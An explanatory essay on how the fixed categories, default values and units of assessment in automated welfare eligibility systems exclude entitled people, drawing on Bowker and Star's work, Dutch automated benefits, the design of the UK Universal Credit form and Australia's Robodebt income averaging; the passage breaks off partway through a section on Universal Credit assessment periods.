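# How automated eligibility systems exclude people through their fixed categories

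## What eligibility interfaces and category schemas are

Welfare agencies, public health insurers and care services settle millions of claims a year for money, medical cover or help at home. Software now makes a large share of these decisions. It works from a record of the claimant, which somebody must first create by typing a date, choosing from a list or ticking an answer on a screen. An *eligibility interface* is the form, portal, chatbot or assessor's screen used to enter a person's circumstances into a system that decides on help. A *category schema* is the fixed set of questions, permitted answers, record types, codes and levels that the system can store and act on.

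Suppose a woman and her brother care for her father in alternate months, and a form asks her "Are you the main carer?" and accepts only yes or no. The record will contain her answer but not the arrangement with her brother. If she answers "no" and is therefore refused a payment that the law grants her, she has suffered an *exclusion error*, which means that a person entitled to help does not get it, or gets less than the rules provide. Agencies discover some of these errors on appeal or at audit. A *silent exclusion* is an exclusion error that the system's own records do not show as an error. Hers is silent because the file contains a complete form, a permitted answer and a refusal that follows from it.

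### One application, from statute to letter

Dutch child benefit is a very simple benefit, and *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces it from a child's birth to payment. By law, parents with children under 18 receive a payment, and the amount changes when a child turns 6 and again at 12. If/then rules like these are easy to turn into software, as *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) points out. When a law only lists the interests an official must weigh, somebody has to replace the weighing with conditions before a computer can apply it. At this first step from law to software, the category schema is the list of conditions and thresholds.

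Parents have few questions to answer at the next step. The municipality registers the birth and enters the child in the municipal personal records database under a unique number. The data then pass to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit and whose software prepares an application. Parents check the application and, in standard cases, need do nothing more. The schema at this step is the set of fields that parents can confirm or correct, most of which another office filled in for its own purposes.

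The bank then stores a set of values, such as a number and a date of birth. The schema now consists of record types and formats, and it usually includes *defaults*, the values or categories a system assigns when nothing else has been established. For example, a program might read an empty "date of departure" field as "still resident".

A *rule engine* is a program that checks stored values against coded conditions and then works out the result. In 2014, software decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the software had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the family's situation had an international aspect that the database held too little information about. Other schemes use a score instead. An assessor's answers earn points, and cut-offs convert the total into a level of care. In those schemes, the points and levels are also part of the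 schema.

Finally, the parents receive a letter with the decision. When the child later turns 6 or 12, the amount changes, but they see the underlying decision only if they ask for it. The bank's result also goes to a second agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. A means-tested scheme needs a *unit of assessment*, the person, household or period of time over which the agency works out entitlement. The choice of unit can harm applicants as much as any question on the form. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials caused harm through the period they used, spreading a year's income evenly across fortnights.

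### People whom a schema cannot tell apart

A *cell* is the set of all people whom a schema describes identically and whom the system therefore treats identically. If *x* is everything true of a person, *s(x)* is the record the schema makes of that person, and *f* is the rule, then the decision is *f(s(x))*. Two people *x* and *y* with the same record, so that *s(x) = s(y)*, get the same decision whatever the rule is. If the law entitles *x* but not *y*, the system will be wrong about one of them whether it pays both or refuses both. The agency cannot fix this by improving the rule. It needs a finer schema or an official who can consider facts outside the record.

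Other errors are in the rule itself. The records of *x* and *y* differ as they should, but the code handles one of them wrongly. An auditor can look for these errors by entering a *test household*, an invented but realistic applicant, into the system and checking the result. A badly mixed cell is harder to find because the tester has to think of a circumstance that no question covers.

More questions would split the cells, but the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes/no questions give up to 1,024 cells. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes a 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death with some 8,300 terms, enough for 34 million possible combinations. A complete guide to filling in the certificate would have run to 61 volumes of 1,000 pages. Every workable schema omits some differences, many of which don't matter legally.

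### Classification, residual categories and torque

*Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star's standard work on what happens when institutions classify people and things, defines a classification system as a set of boxes used to do bureaucratic or scientific work. An ideal system would follow consistent principles, have categories that do not overlap, and cover everything in its field. None of the working systems they had examined met these conditions, and they doubted that any could.

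Bowker and Star were most interested in how people stop noticing the work of classifying. Doctors, priests and feminists have long disagreed about when a life begins, but for international death statistics a committee had to settle the question by the number of attempted breaths and the weight of the infant. A clerk filling in the form sees a box and no sign of that disagreement. The same happens when a drafting team decides what "main carer" means. People notice the category again when it breaks down or when somebody contests it. Bowker and Star do not call for abolishing categories, because they think every category inescapably favours some point of view and silences another. They want designers to keep traces of how a category came about, so that others can reopen the decision.

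A *residual category* ("other", "none of the above", "unknown") holds whatever a schema's named categories do not cover. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists examples ranging from "refused to answer" to "incoherent", and observes that people may be put in the same one for unrelated reasons. An "incoherent" reply might come from a person with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language or somebody tired of surveys. Cases often end up in a residual category because they are rare. The Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations reserves codes ending in 99 for jobs too rare to list, and Star notes that "Prime Minister" is a residual by that standard.

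Statisticians have learned to manage residual categories such as "other". The International Classification of Diseases, for example, spreads "not elsewhere classified" codes throughout its chapters and never uses the label as a top-level heading, so that uncertainty is not concentrated in one place. This protects the statistics but does not help a claimant who has ticked "other". The agency's rule for that answer determines whether the claim is paid, refused, or sent to a person for review.

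*Torque* is Bowker and Star's word for the strain on a life that fits a classification badly. They took it from two settings. Patients in tuberculosis sanatoria waited years for release while their test results, their doctors' opinions of their character and their own plans conflicted. In South Africa under apartheid, an official race category determined where people of mixed descent could live and work, and over 100,000 people formally appealed, most of them unsuccessfully. These are extreme cases, and the book offers no way to measure torque, but the term is useful for describing harm that doesn't show up in counts of refusals. For example, a man whose illness comes and goes may receive his full benefit but have to present himself as permanently ill year after year.

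### From officials with discretion to decisions in software

Fixed categories replaced the judgment of frontline officials, which was not always kinder. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucrats* for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion in granting benefits or imposing sanctions. He argued that because the rules they work under never cover every case, their habits and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

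According to Bovens and Zouridis, the officials who first handled Dutch student grants knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to hear how they were doing. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education.

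The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the step before. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required standard information. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a detailed new statute in 1986, clerks typed in students' forms, and the computer made the decision and printed the letter. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level bureaucracy*. When applicants began to enter their own data, the clerks started to disappear too. The result was a *system-level bureaucracy*, in which a person looks at a case only after a complaint or objection.

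Agencies had good reasons to automate these decisions. One was the caseload. Zouridis and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authorities receive 11 million returns a year and that the computer decides about 90% of them. Another was equal treatment, including a check on officials' prejudices, since an expert system cannot see who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where software supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was partial and officials relied on it too much. Software treats people with the same records equally, however, even though they may differ in legally relevant ways.

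Discretion also moved to system designers, who choose the definitions and decide what vague terms mean without ever meeting a claimant. When designers translated the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022), in *Dismantling Digital Cages*, observed and interviewed people in one consortium of public organisations and found that design work often focused on the technical product and disregarded its normative basis. A study of one consortium cannot show how common this is.

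Bovens and Zouridis call the other danger digital rigidity. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. After the fines moved to an automated system in 1990, the law no longer allowed such reductions and the agency had no way to make them. Bovens and Zouridis's partial remedy is the hardship clause, a legal provision for cases the rules did not foresee. Such a clause needs an *override*, a human official's power to replace the system's result, and it helps only claimants who learn that it exists and manage to reach the official.

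Later research suggests that automation has not entirely removed officials' discretion. Studies reviewed by Zouridis and colleagues found that inspectors still behaved strategically and that room for interpretation remained, though out of sight. Where staff still enter the data, they can shape what they enter. This is hard for an auditor to detect, because an official who bends an answer to help somebody leaves an ordinary record. Poelen and van Oers, in *The Digitalisation of Dutch Civic Integration*, likewise conclude from interviews with municipal officers and language teachers that officials' discretion has changed form, in what they call a "web-level bureaucracy". Newcomers with weak digital skills did worse on an intake test that affects their later opportunities. *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) adds another term to this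 series in its study of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

Most eligibility systems in use are still rule engines. Even the Dutch tax returns that went to human officials were selected by predefined fraud risk rules. Some agencies add a statistical model, which estimates a risk or a need from past cases, and some use language models, the software behind chatbots, to answer claimants' questions or turn documents into entries. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, examines data-driven governance inside Rotterdam's welfare system. A preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, warns that tools built on statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases. A statistical model that uses only the stored values is also limited by the system's categories, so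 it gives two people with the same record the same score.

### Four outcomes that look alike from outside

An outside observer may be unable to tell whether someone struggling without the help a neighbour gets was lawfully refused, was wrongfully refused, was placed in too low a level or never applied. It is also hard to tell from the agency's files.

Suppose a care allowance has an income limit. One man earns more than the limit, so the agency lawfully refuses him and stores a reason code. A woman earns less, but the software counts a single back payment as regular income, so she is wrongly refused with the same code. A third claimant needs help at night, but the assessment covers only the day and places him in too low a level. The agency's statistics count his claim as successful. A fourth person reads the first page of the form, decides the allowance is for other people and never applies,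 so the agency has no file on them. An official studying the refusal rate could not tell the first two cases apart and would not see the other two.

*Take-up*, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, accounts for people who never applied. But calculating it requires an estimate of how many people are entitled, which the agency's own files cannot provide, and it usually counts people assigned too low a level of support as served.

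A *procedural denial* is a refusal or termination for missing paperwork or a missed step, without a finding that the person is ineligible. It is harder to classify because the agency may have followed its procedure exactly, making the refusal lawful in that sense, even though the person meets every condition of the benefit itself. Judged by those conditions, such a denial is an exclusion error. The stored reason, "documents not received", does not show whether the person would have qualified.

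Researchers who study *administrative burden*, the costs a person bears in dealing with the state, examine why entitled people miss steps or never begin. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides these costs into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort spent on forms and documents) and psychological costs (the emotional toll of the encounter). A category schema can raise all three. Claimants judge from the wording of a question whether a benefit is meant for them, they have to find documents that match the list, and they may have to describe themselves in terms they find degrading.

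The learning costs can be large. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) cites American research from a decade earlier in which about half of the eligible people who did not receive food stamps believed that they did not qualify. In the same research, 27% of likely eligible non-recipients said they would not apply, many because they did not want to depend on government handouts or have others know of their need. Whether that is exclusion or free choice is a matter of judgement, but this literature counts stigma as a psychological cost, so on its view the choice may not be free.

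Burdens can serve legitimate purposes, as Moynihan and colleagues stress, and a means-tested programme has to ask applicants for more because it must separate those who are eligible from those who are not. Other burdens arise from an agency's own habits. *Administrative Exclusion* (Brodkin and Majmundar, 2010) describes agencies as informal gatekeepers, whose complicated or confusing practices add hidden burdens to claiming, beyond their formal power to decide. *The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (Roll, Despard and Chun, 2025), a report on a national survey of low-wage American workers, points to complex eligibility and documentation rules in food assistance and public health insurance.

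The state can also take on the paperwork itself. In the Netherlands, parents receive a child benefit application that is already filled in, so even those who had never heard of the scheme can get their money by checking a few fields. If the database holds too little information about a family, a civil servant has to handle the case, and the family presumably has to do some of the paperwork again.

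## How questions and answer lists leave people out

Few claimants receive a prefilled form. In the United Kingdom, anyone who needs Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, normally opens an online account and works through a list of headings such as housing, health and earnings. The "submit claim" button appears only after they finish the last heading. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, provides free-text boxes only for the claimant's name, address and health conditions. Claimants have to fit any other circumstance into a listed answer or a field with a set format.

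The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity that advises on benefits and brings test cases, examines this form screen by screen in *You reap what you code* (2023). Its researchers interviewed claimants and advisers, collected advisers' case reports, sent freedom of information requests to the DWP and drew mock-ups of the screens. Most of the cases concern people who found an adviser, so they show how a failure happens but not how common it is.

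### Missing questions and the values that replace them

Universal Credit helps with rent, but a single private tenant under 35 without children can usually get only the rate for a room in a shared home. The law allows the higher one-bedroom rate for people on certain disability benefits, young care leavers, and people who have spent at least three months in homeless accommodation with support. CPAG found no questions on the form about any of these circumstances. DWP explained that staff who verify the rent have a list of the exemptions, but that claimants must identify themselves as exempt. One adviser reported that a 29-year-old woman who had moved from supported homeless accommodation into a private tenancy received the shared rate and owed more than £2,000 in rent.

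Most people would not realise that three months in a hostel affects their rent allowance years later. For tenants on disability benefits, DWP already held the information and did not need to ask. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the department must ask the right questions and that claimants must answer them as best they can. CPAG's *UC backdater* cites a 2014 tribunal ruling that a claim form without the relevant questions can amount to an "official error", a legal ground for correcting an old decision. But somebody has to notice the error first, and nothing alerts claimants that they have been excluded.

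When a form doesn't ask for information the system needs, the system uses a default. Universal Credit normally starts on the day the claimant submits the form. The law allows it to start up to a month earlier for people who could not reasonably have claimed sooner for certain reasons, including disability and system failure. But the form has no question about the start date, so the system uses the date of submission. CPAG describes a woman whose husband, who had handled the family's benefits, died of Covid at the end of November. She was isolating with three children and seriously unwell from cancer treatment. She claimed on 20 December, DWP made the award on 20 January, and on 1 February she asked DWP to cover the three weeks before her claim. DWP refused, telling her that whether she met the conditions was irrelevant because a revision could not add earlier dates.

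The Upper Tribunal rejected that position in 2022, in the case of a young man with autism, and the Court of Appeal agreed in March 2024. DWP had argued that, after submitting the form and before the decision, claimants could ask for an earlier date in their journal, the message page of their online account. The judges replied that this could "hardly be described as obvious", according to CPAG's *Court of Appeal upholds decision against DWP on backdated payments*. The ruling helps only people who learn of the rule, since DWP's *Backdating*, staff guidance deposited in Parliament in 2025, still treats an earlier start as something the claimant requests. *How do I claim Universal Credit*, a guide from the charity Turn2us, still tells claimants to ask as soon as they can.

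A wrong default can also come back after someone corrects it. When an adviser got the one-bedroom rate for a disabled client, the case manager said the client would have to leave a journal note every month to prompt staff to correct the payment by hand. The adviser thought this was unrealistic for a man who struggled with daily life.

### Answers that do not fit

The claim begins with a question about whether the claimant has a partner. The possible answers are a partner who lives with the claimant, a partner who lives elsewhere, and no partner. None of these describes a woman whose boyfriend stays four nights a week. She also has to decide on her own whether they legally count as a couple, which under UK law depends on several features of their life together. If she answers that they live together, they must claim jointly, and DWP will count his income and savings as well as hers.

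Claimants told CPAG's interviewers about similar trouble elsewhere in the form. One complained that it required yes or no answers where there are "lots of grey areas", with no space to explain and no way to move on without answering. Another was a student, and students can get Universal Credit only if an exception applies. She had to fill in the form again because DWP told her she had put information in the wrong place.

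Sex and gender fields can cause the same difficulty. Since the end of 2018, German law has allowed some people to register as "divers" instead of male or female. A benefit form that lists only male and female has no correct answer for them. This need not change their entitlement, as most benefits do not depend on sex. Harm is more likely later, when a computer compares the answer with an official register and finds a mismatch. In a relationship field, by contrast, the answer often directly changes the amount of the benefit.

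In other cases, the system can store only one answer for a family, even though different answers are true of different members. According to New Start's *Digital Universal Credit system denying claimants support, research shows*, which reports on CPAG's research, the Universal Credit system cannot verify one child in a family separately from the others. If a mother of three has satisfactory papers for two children but there is a problem with the third, the system withholds the payment for all three, although the law entitles her to the money for the two.

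The form also asks couples with children which of them is the primary carer. Turn2us' *Online claim form* explains that the choice affects what each parent must do in return for the benefit, and that DWP expects parents not to swap roles often. Couples can answer "neither", but parents who share the care equally cannot answer "both".

### Compulsory fields and untrue answers

The online Universal Credit form does not let claimants leave a question blank, and many struggle with the one about bank details. A bank account is not a legal condition of Universal Credit, and DWP needs the details only to pay claimants. On the older paper forms, claimants could leave this section empty and supply the details later. A Ukrainian woman read on the government's website that she needed an account, so she did not complete her claim until she had opened one, nine days after she arrived in the UK. Entitlement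 starts when the claim is submitted, so a claimant who is delayed in this way loses money. Sophie Howes of CPAG reports that people without a National Insurance number, the UK's personal number for tax and benefits, also struggle to claim online even when they meet the legal conditions.

Name and address requirements can exclude people in the same way. Some forms require a bank account, which people without a fixed address often find hard to open. A person with a single name cannot truthfully complete a form that requires both a first name and a surname. American visas print "FNU", for "first name unknown", in such cases, and another office's computer may then store it as the person's name.

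Under UK regulations, a claimant who submits an incomplete, or "defective", claim has a month or longer to correct it and keeps the original claim date. But DWP told its own advisory committee that it was "almost impossible" to make a defective claim for Universal Credit, because the form does not let claimants submit it with a question unanswered. CPAG took the matter to the Upper Tribunal, which decided in 2020 that no claim exists until the claimant clicks "submit claim". So in law, a person who gives up at the bank question has not made a claim, and DWP has no refusal to count.

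The software also cannot accept claims made in advance. One set of DWP guidance allows young people leaving care to claim during the month before their 18th birthday, when a social worker can still help them. But when one 17-year-old claimed early, DWP refused the claim, and the new one was not submitted until two weeks after the birthday.

Some claimants get past a compulsory field by entering something untrue. The Universal Credit system checks that the account number and sort code match, but after three failed attempts it lets the claimant continue with generic details. DWP disclosed this in evidence to a tribunal, but CPAG could not find it on the form or published anywhere else. Claimants who telephone should learn that they can use a friend's or relative's account for the first payment, or collect the money with a card or voucher code. Those who enter generic details online must then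 tick a declaration that their information is complete and correct, below a warning that wrong information can lead to prosecution, and a careful person might well give up at that point.

### The least error that a schema allows

In each of these failures, the form puts eligible and ineligible households in the same category. Suppose a system codes 200 households as "over the income limit", and ten of them qualify anyway through a status that the form does not cover. Refusing all 200 wrongly excludes ten households, while paying all 200 means 190 payments without legal grounds. Choosing at random does not help, because if the system pays each household with probability *p*, the expected number of errors is 10(1 − *p*) + 190*p*, or 10 + 180*p*, which is never below ten.

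The same reasoning works for a whole scheme. In each cell *c*, let *a* be the number of people entitled to the benefit and *b* the number not entitled. Every rule that uses only the stored fields makes at least this many errors:

*E* ≥ Σ over all cells *c* of min(*a*, *b*)

The minimum number of errors is found by taking the smaller group in each cell, either the entitled or the not entitled, and adding these numbers together. Suppose the example has a second cell of 300 households coded "under the limit", 15 of which have disqualifying savings that the form doesn't ask about. The minimum is then 10 + 15 = 25 errors in 500 decisions. The system can apply the law exactly only if everyone in each cell has the same entitlement. Where a scheme pays several different amounts, the minimum for each cell is the number of people outside the largest group owed the same amount.

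The floor does not determine who bears the errors, but an agency that wants as few errors as possible will give everyone in a cell the decision that is correct for the larger group. In the first cell it refuses everybody, which is right in 95% of cases and wrong for every household that was entitled. It would do the same even if it regarded a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment, unless it thought the refusal more than 19 times as bad. Legal exemptions usually cover small groups, so the people in them are likely to be the minority in their cell. CPAG notes that the missing questions harm only those for whom Parliament wrote the exemptions, such as disabled people, care leavers and people escaping domestic violence.

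Adding a question about the special status splits the cell. If everyone answers correctly, it divides into groups of ten and 190, and its share of the floor falls to zero. If three of the ten misunderstand the question and answer "no", they join the 190, and the cell's share of the floor is three. Splitting a cell can never raise the floor, although a badly written rule can still do worse than the floor.

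To calculate the bound, an agency has to know how many entitled people each cell contains, and it does not know this because it has not asked. The bound also covers only people who have a record, so it leaves out the claimant who gave up at the bank question.

### What happens to people in "other"

Some designers add "other" to the list so that everybody has something to tick. Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, define residual categories more broadly, as those that a classification system cannot formally represent, so a person can be in one even if the form has no box for it. The 29-year-old tenant was in a residual category because the form could not record her stay in homeless accommodation and the system treated her as an ordinary tenant under 35. Star and Bowker argue that exploring the silences that form around people in this position is ethical and political work.

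The value of an "other" box on a form depends on where the answer goes. Suppose the form in the worked example has a box for "other circumstances", and 30 of the 200 households tick it, including nine of the ten that qualify. If those 30 files go to an official who can telephone the households and override the result, the official can pay the nine after 30 interviews, leaving one error. An official who sees only the same fields as the software can do no better than the software.

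The software may also treat "other" as "no". The agency then refuses all ten households, though nine believe they have told it about their situation. Or the form may store the answer, but no program or person ever reads it. Star describes residual categories as discarding information that somebody, perhaps the form's designer, considers irrelevant.

The resulting record can look like a success. Star met a homeless man in San Diego who was selling his prescribed HIV drugs to buy food, while he appeared in the statistics as receiving treatment. She also distinguishes people who are, as far as they know, the only "other" from people who are among millions and can become a social movement. People who fill in a benefit form alone at home cannot see how many others ticked the same box, but the agency can see the number and could publish it.

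Some agencies put a short online test before the application. Tarkkala and colleagues found that these pre-screening tests can give useful advice but can also become a new barrier to public services, as Saikkonen and Choroszewicz (2025) summarise in *Fostering the Socially and Ecologically Sustainable Digitalisation of Welfare States*. If a test has no answer that fits someone's circumstances and turns them away, there may be no application for anyone to review.

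### The cost of asking more

A designer might object that every added question also drives some people away. One claimant told CPAG that she found Universal Credit easier than two disability benefits because it asked fewer questions. Simple, standard claims are also quick to process. CPAG's *Universal credit and access to justice* (2021) credits DWP with handling nearly a million claims in a fortnight early in the pandemic, partly because the computer calculates awards automatically.

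Many people also fail to finish the existing form. In the year to February 2023, about a third of the 2.9 million registrations for Universal Credit did not lead to a claim. Two in ten claimants lost at least a day's benefit because of the time they took to finish, and 4% lost 15 days or more. The form's length and questions that people cannot answer may both be part of the reason. Some claimants do not realise that they have not finished. One benefits adviser, claiming for herself, discovered about two weeks later that she had never submitted the form. DWP once studied how a second security check affected drop-out, but it told CPAG that it had not commissioned regular reports on abandoned claims, so nobody can say how many people would drop out because of an extra question.

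Whether an extra question is worth adding depends heavily on who has to answer it. Suppose 10,000 people start a form and the question makes one in 500 give up. If everyone has to answer it, the form loses 20 people to help the ten households in the worked example, which does more harm than good if most of the 20 were entitled. If only the 200 households coded "over the income limit" see the question, the expected loss is less than one household. CPAG accepts that DWP may want to spare claimants irrelevant questions. It asks for the minimum questioning needed to show whether a follow-up is necessary, and for a "don't know" option wherever the law does not require the information. Neither would lengthen the form much for most people, and "don't know" would let claimants submit on the first day and keep their claim date.

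Some people need help with even a well-designed form. In a Dutch study summarised by Saikkonen and Choroszewicz, Rebergen and colleagues found that digital welfare systems work well for well-off people with simple needs, but people in complex situations often struggle. Many turned to public libraries, where staff could help with the computer but had no training in the welfare system.

Follow-up questions can also leave people out, because they appear only after certain answers. Universal Credit already had one in 2023, about the extra bedroom that the law allows when, for example, a disabled child cannot share a room. The system showed it only to claimants who had declared a child on disability benefits, had a spare room and rented from a social landlord. Private tenants and disabled adults in social housing never saw it, although the law can allow them an extra bedroom too. DWP has told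 CPAG that it will extend the question to everyone who might qualify, but has not given a date.

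## Fixed periods and households: Robodebt and Universal Credit

A form can include every relevant question and still lead to people being assessed over the wrong period or together with the wrong relatives. Before a system can measure earnings, somebody must decide whether to count them by the week, the month or the year, and whose earnings to include. Those decisions set the unit of assessment, and designers usually make them once for everybody.

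Australia calculates income support by the fortnight and income tax by the year. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government converted yearly tax figures into fortnightly ones to calculate benefit overpayments, and unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people.

### How Robodebt produced a debt

People on income support in Australia report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits service. By law, the payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so that help arrives when they have little or nothing. Employers separately report wages to the tax office.

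The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years. It used a mismatch only as a reason to look closer. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, obtained pay details from the employer. In 2023 a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, described what replaced those reviews. The law blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its overview, which gives the following steps:

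1. The department obtained the income that an employer had reported for a person in a financial year, with the dates of employment the employer had given.
2. Software compared this figure with the person's own reports to Centrelink. If they differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights in the employer's dates. For a full year, it divided by 26.
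4. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money back, with a 10% penalty in many cases. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take tax refunds or send debt collectors.

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights, when she has no income and truthfully reports zero. The example assumes that a claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the taper). She is therefore entitled to the full benefit for the whole of her claim.

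Her employer has reported $13,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26. It now shows $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing:

($500 − $150) × 50% = $175 a fortnight

$175 × 13 = $2,275

She owes nothing and receives a bill for $2,275. The penalty would raise it to $2,502.50.

A cleaner who earns $500 every fortnight of the year and draws a reduced benefit throughout also has a yearly total of $13,000, but her average equals her actual pay. The software therefore finds no debt if she reported correctly, and the right debt if she did not. Because both women have the same yearly total, no way of dividing it could be right for both. Exact dates from the employer would have protected the warehouse worker, since spreading her $13,000 over only the 13 fortnights she worked leaves no income in her months on benefit. But employers did not have to state a period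 more precise than the financial year.

The size of the false debt depends on how a person's year divides between work and benefit. With the same wage, free area and taper, it comes out as follows:

| Fortnights in work | Fortnights on benefit | Averaged income per fortnight | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | $115 | $0 |
| 6 | 20 | $231 | $808 |
| 13 | 13 | $500 | $2,275 |
| 20 | 6 | $769 | $1,858 |

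Averaging produces no debt for someone who worked only a few weeks, because their average income stays within the free area. The debt is largest for people who worked a little over half the year. The Federal Court of Australia noted in its summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many benefit recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent jobs, and that averaging is unlikely to match what they earned. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, writes in The Conversation that students are also affected, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

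### The burden of disproof

Recipients could prevent or correct a debt by supplying details of their actual fortnightly pay. Getting this information had been the job of compliance officers, who had legal powers to obtain it from employers that recipients lacked. The department was asking about jobs from up to five years earlier, though its own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

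Many people never saw the letter because the department sent it to the postal address or online account it had on file, which former recipients might have stopped using years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

People who replied could be harmed as much as those who did not. Some logged on and confirmed a correct total for the year, with no warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not find the mistake by reading them.

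### Warnings, court cases and compensation

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A paper to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

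The online system expanded in September 2016 from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, and by December the press was widely reporting wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and, after heavy input from the department, reported in April 2017 that the system calculated accurate debts from the available information. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. Meanwhile, members of an appeals tribunal were setting debts aside because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those individual cases but continued the scheme, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

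Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt to zero, which avoided a ruling in the first case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a constant amount over exactly the dates the employer gave, a condition only steady earners meet. The second case, brought by Amato, ended in November 2019, when the court declared that the averaged data could not prove a debt. That month the minister announced that the government would stop relying on averaged data alone.

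A class action began on the day of that announcement. According to the Federal Court, the government had asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 people. In 2020 the government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. The court approved a further $112 million in 2021. The judge saw little evidence at that time that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

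In its July report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its hearings brought out thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a public body could audit automated decisions. This framework would presumably also cover later tools, such as the one that scores older Australians for aged care.

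Two members of the class action used the new documents to seek to reopen the 2021 settlement and allege that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. The government settled again, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. About 125,000 people had registered for a share. People from whom the government recovered money can take $1,750 without proving loss, or claim more with evidence. Beach expected the last of the individually assessed claims to be paid by July 2028.

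In September 2026 the government announced laws to stop the compensation from counting as income for people now on benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without these laws, compensation for a wrong income calculation could have counted as income and reduced a person's benefit.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found in 2026 that two officials among them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the remaining four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

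### How far Robodebt was exclusion by category

The yearly total was too coarse a category for a fortnightly benefit, and this harmed people with irregular work. To that extent, Robodebt excluded people by category. But the department already had recipients' fortnightly reports and chose to override them with the coarser yearly figure. The online system also accepted payslips, so it could store the correct fortnightly income. It averaged the yearly total by default when recipients could not prove what they had earned in each fortnight.

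Robodebt created debts more than it refused claims. Most of the people affected had received the right benefit at the time and lost money years later. Repaying a false debt was an exclusion error because it left them with less than they were legally entitled to. People still on benefit could also lose part of their current payment. In the department's files, this looked like the successful recovery of an overpayment.

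Some debts were real. About 202,000 of the 648,000 class members received nothing in 2021 because the government had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. The judge thought their claims weak. Officials also knew about the fault from early on. An audit of the categories would have found a problem that the department's own lawyers had put in writing in 2014, so the scheme is weak evidence that better auditing alone would have prevented the harm.

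### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit has the opposite problem and can hurt people whose wages never change. The UK government assesses the benefit over monthly *assessment periods*, the first of which starts on the date of the claim. Under the regulations, the government counts the "actual amounts received" in each period, using figures that the tax authority supplies from employers' payroll reports. If no report arrives during a period, the system normally treats the earnings as nil.

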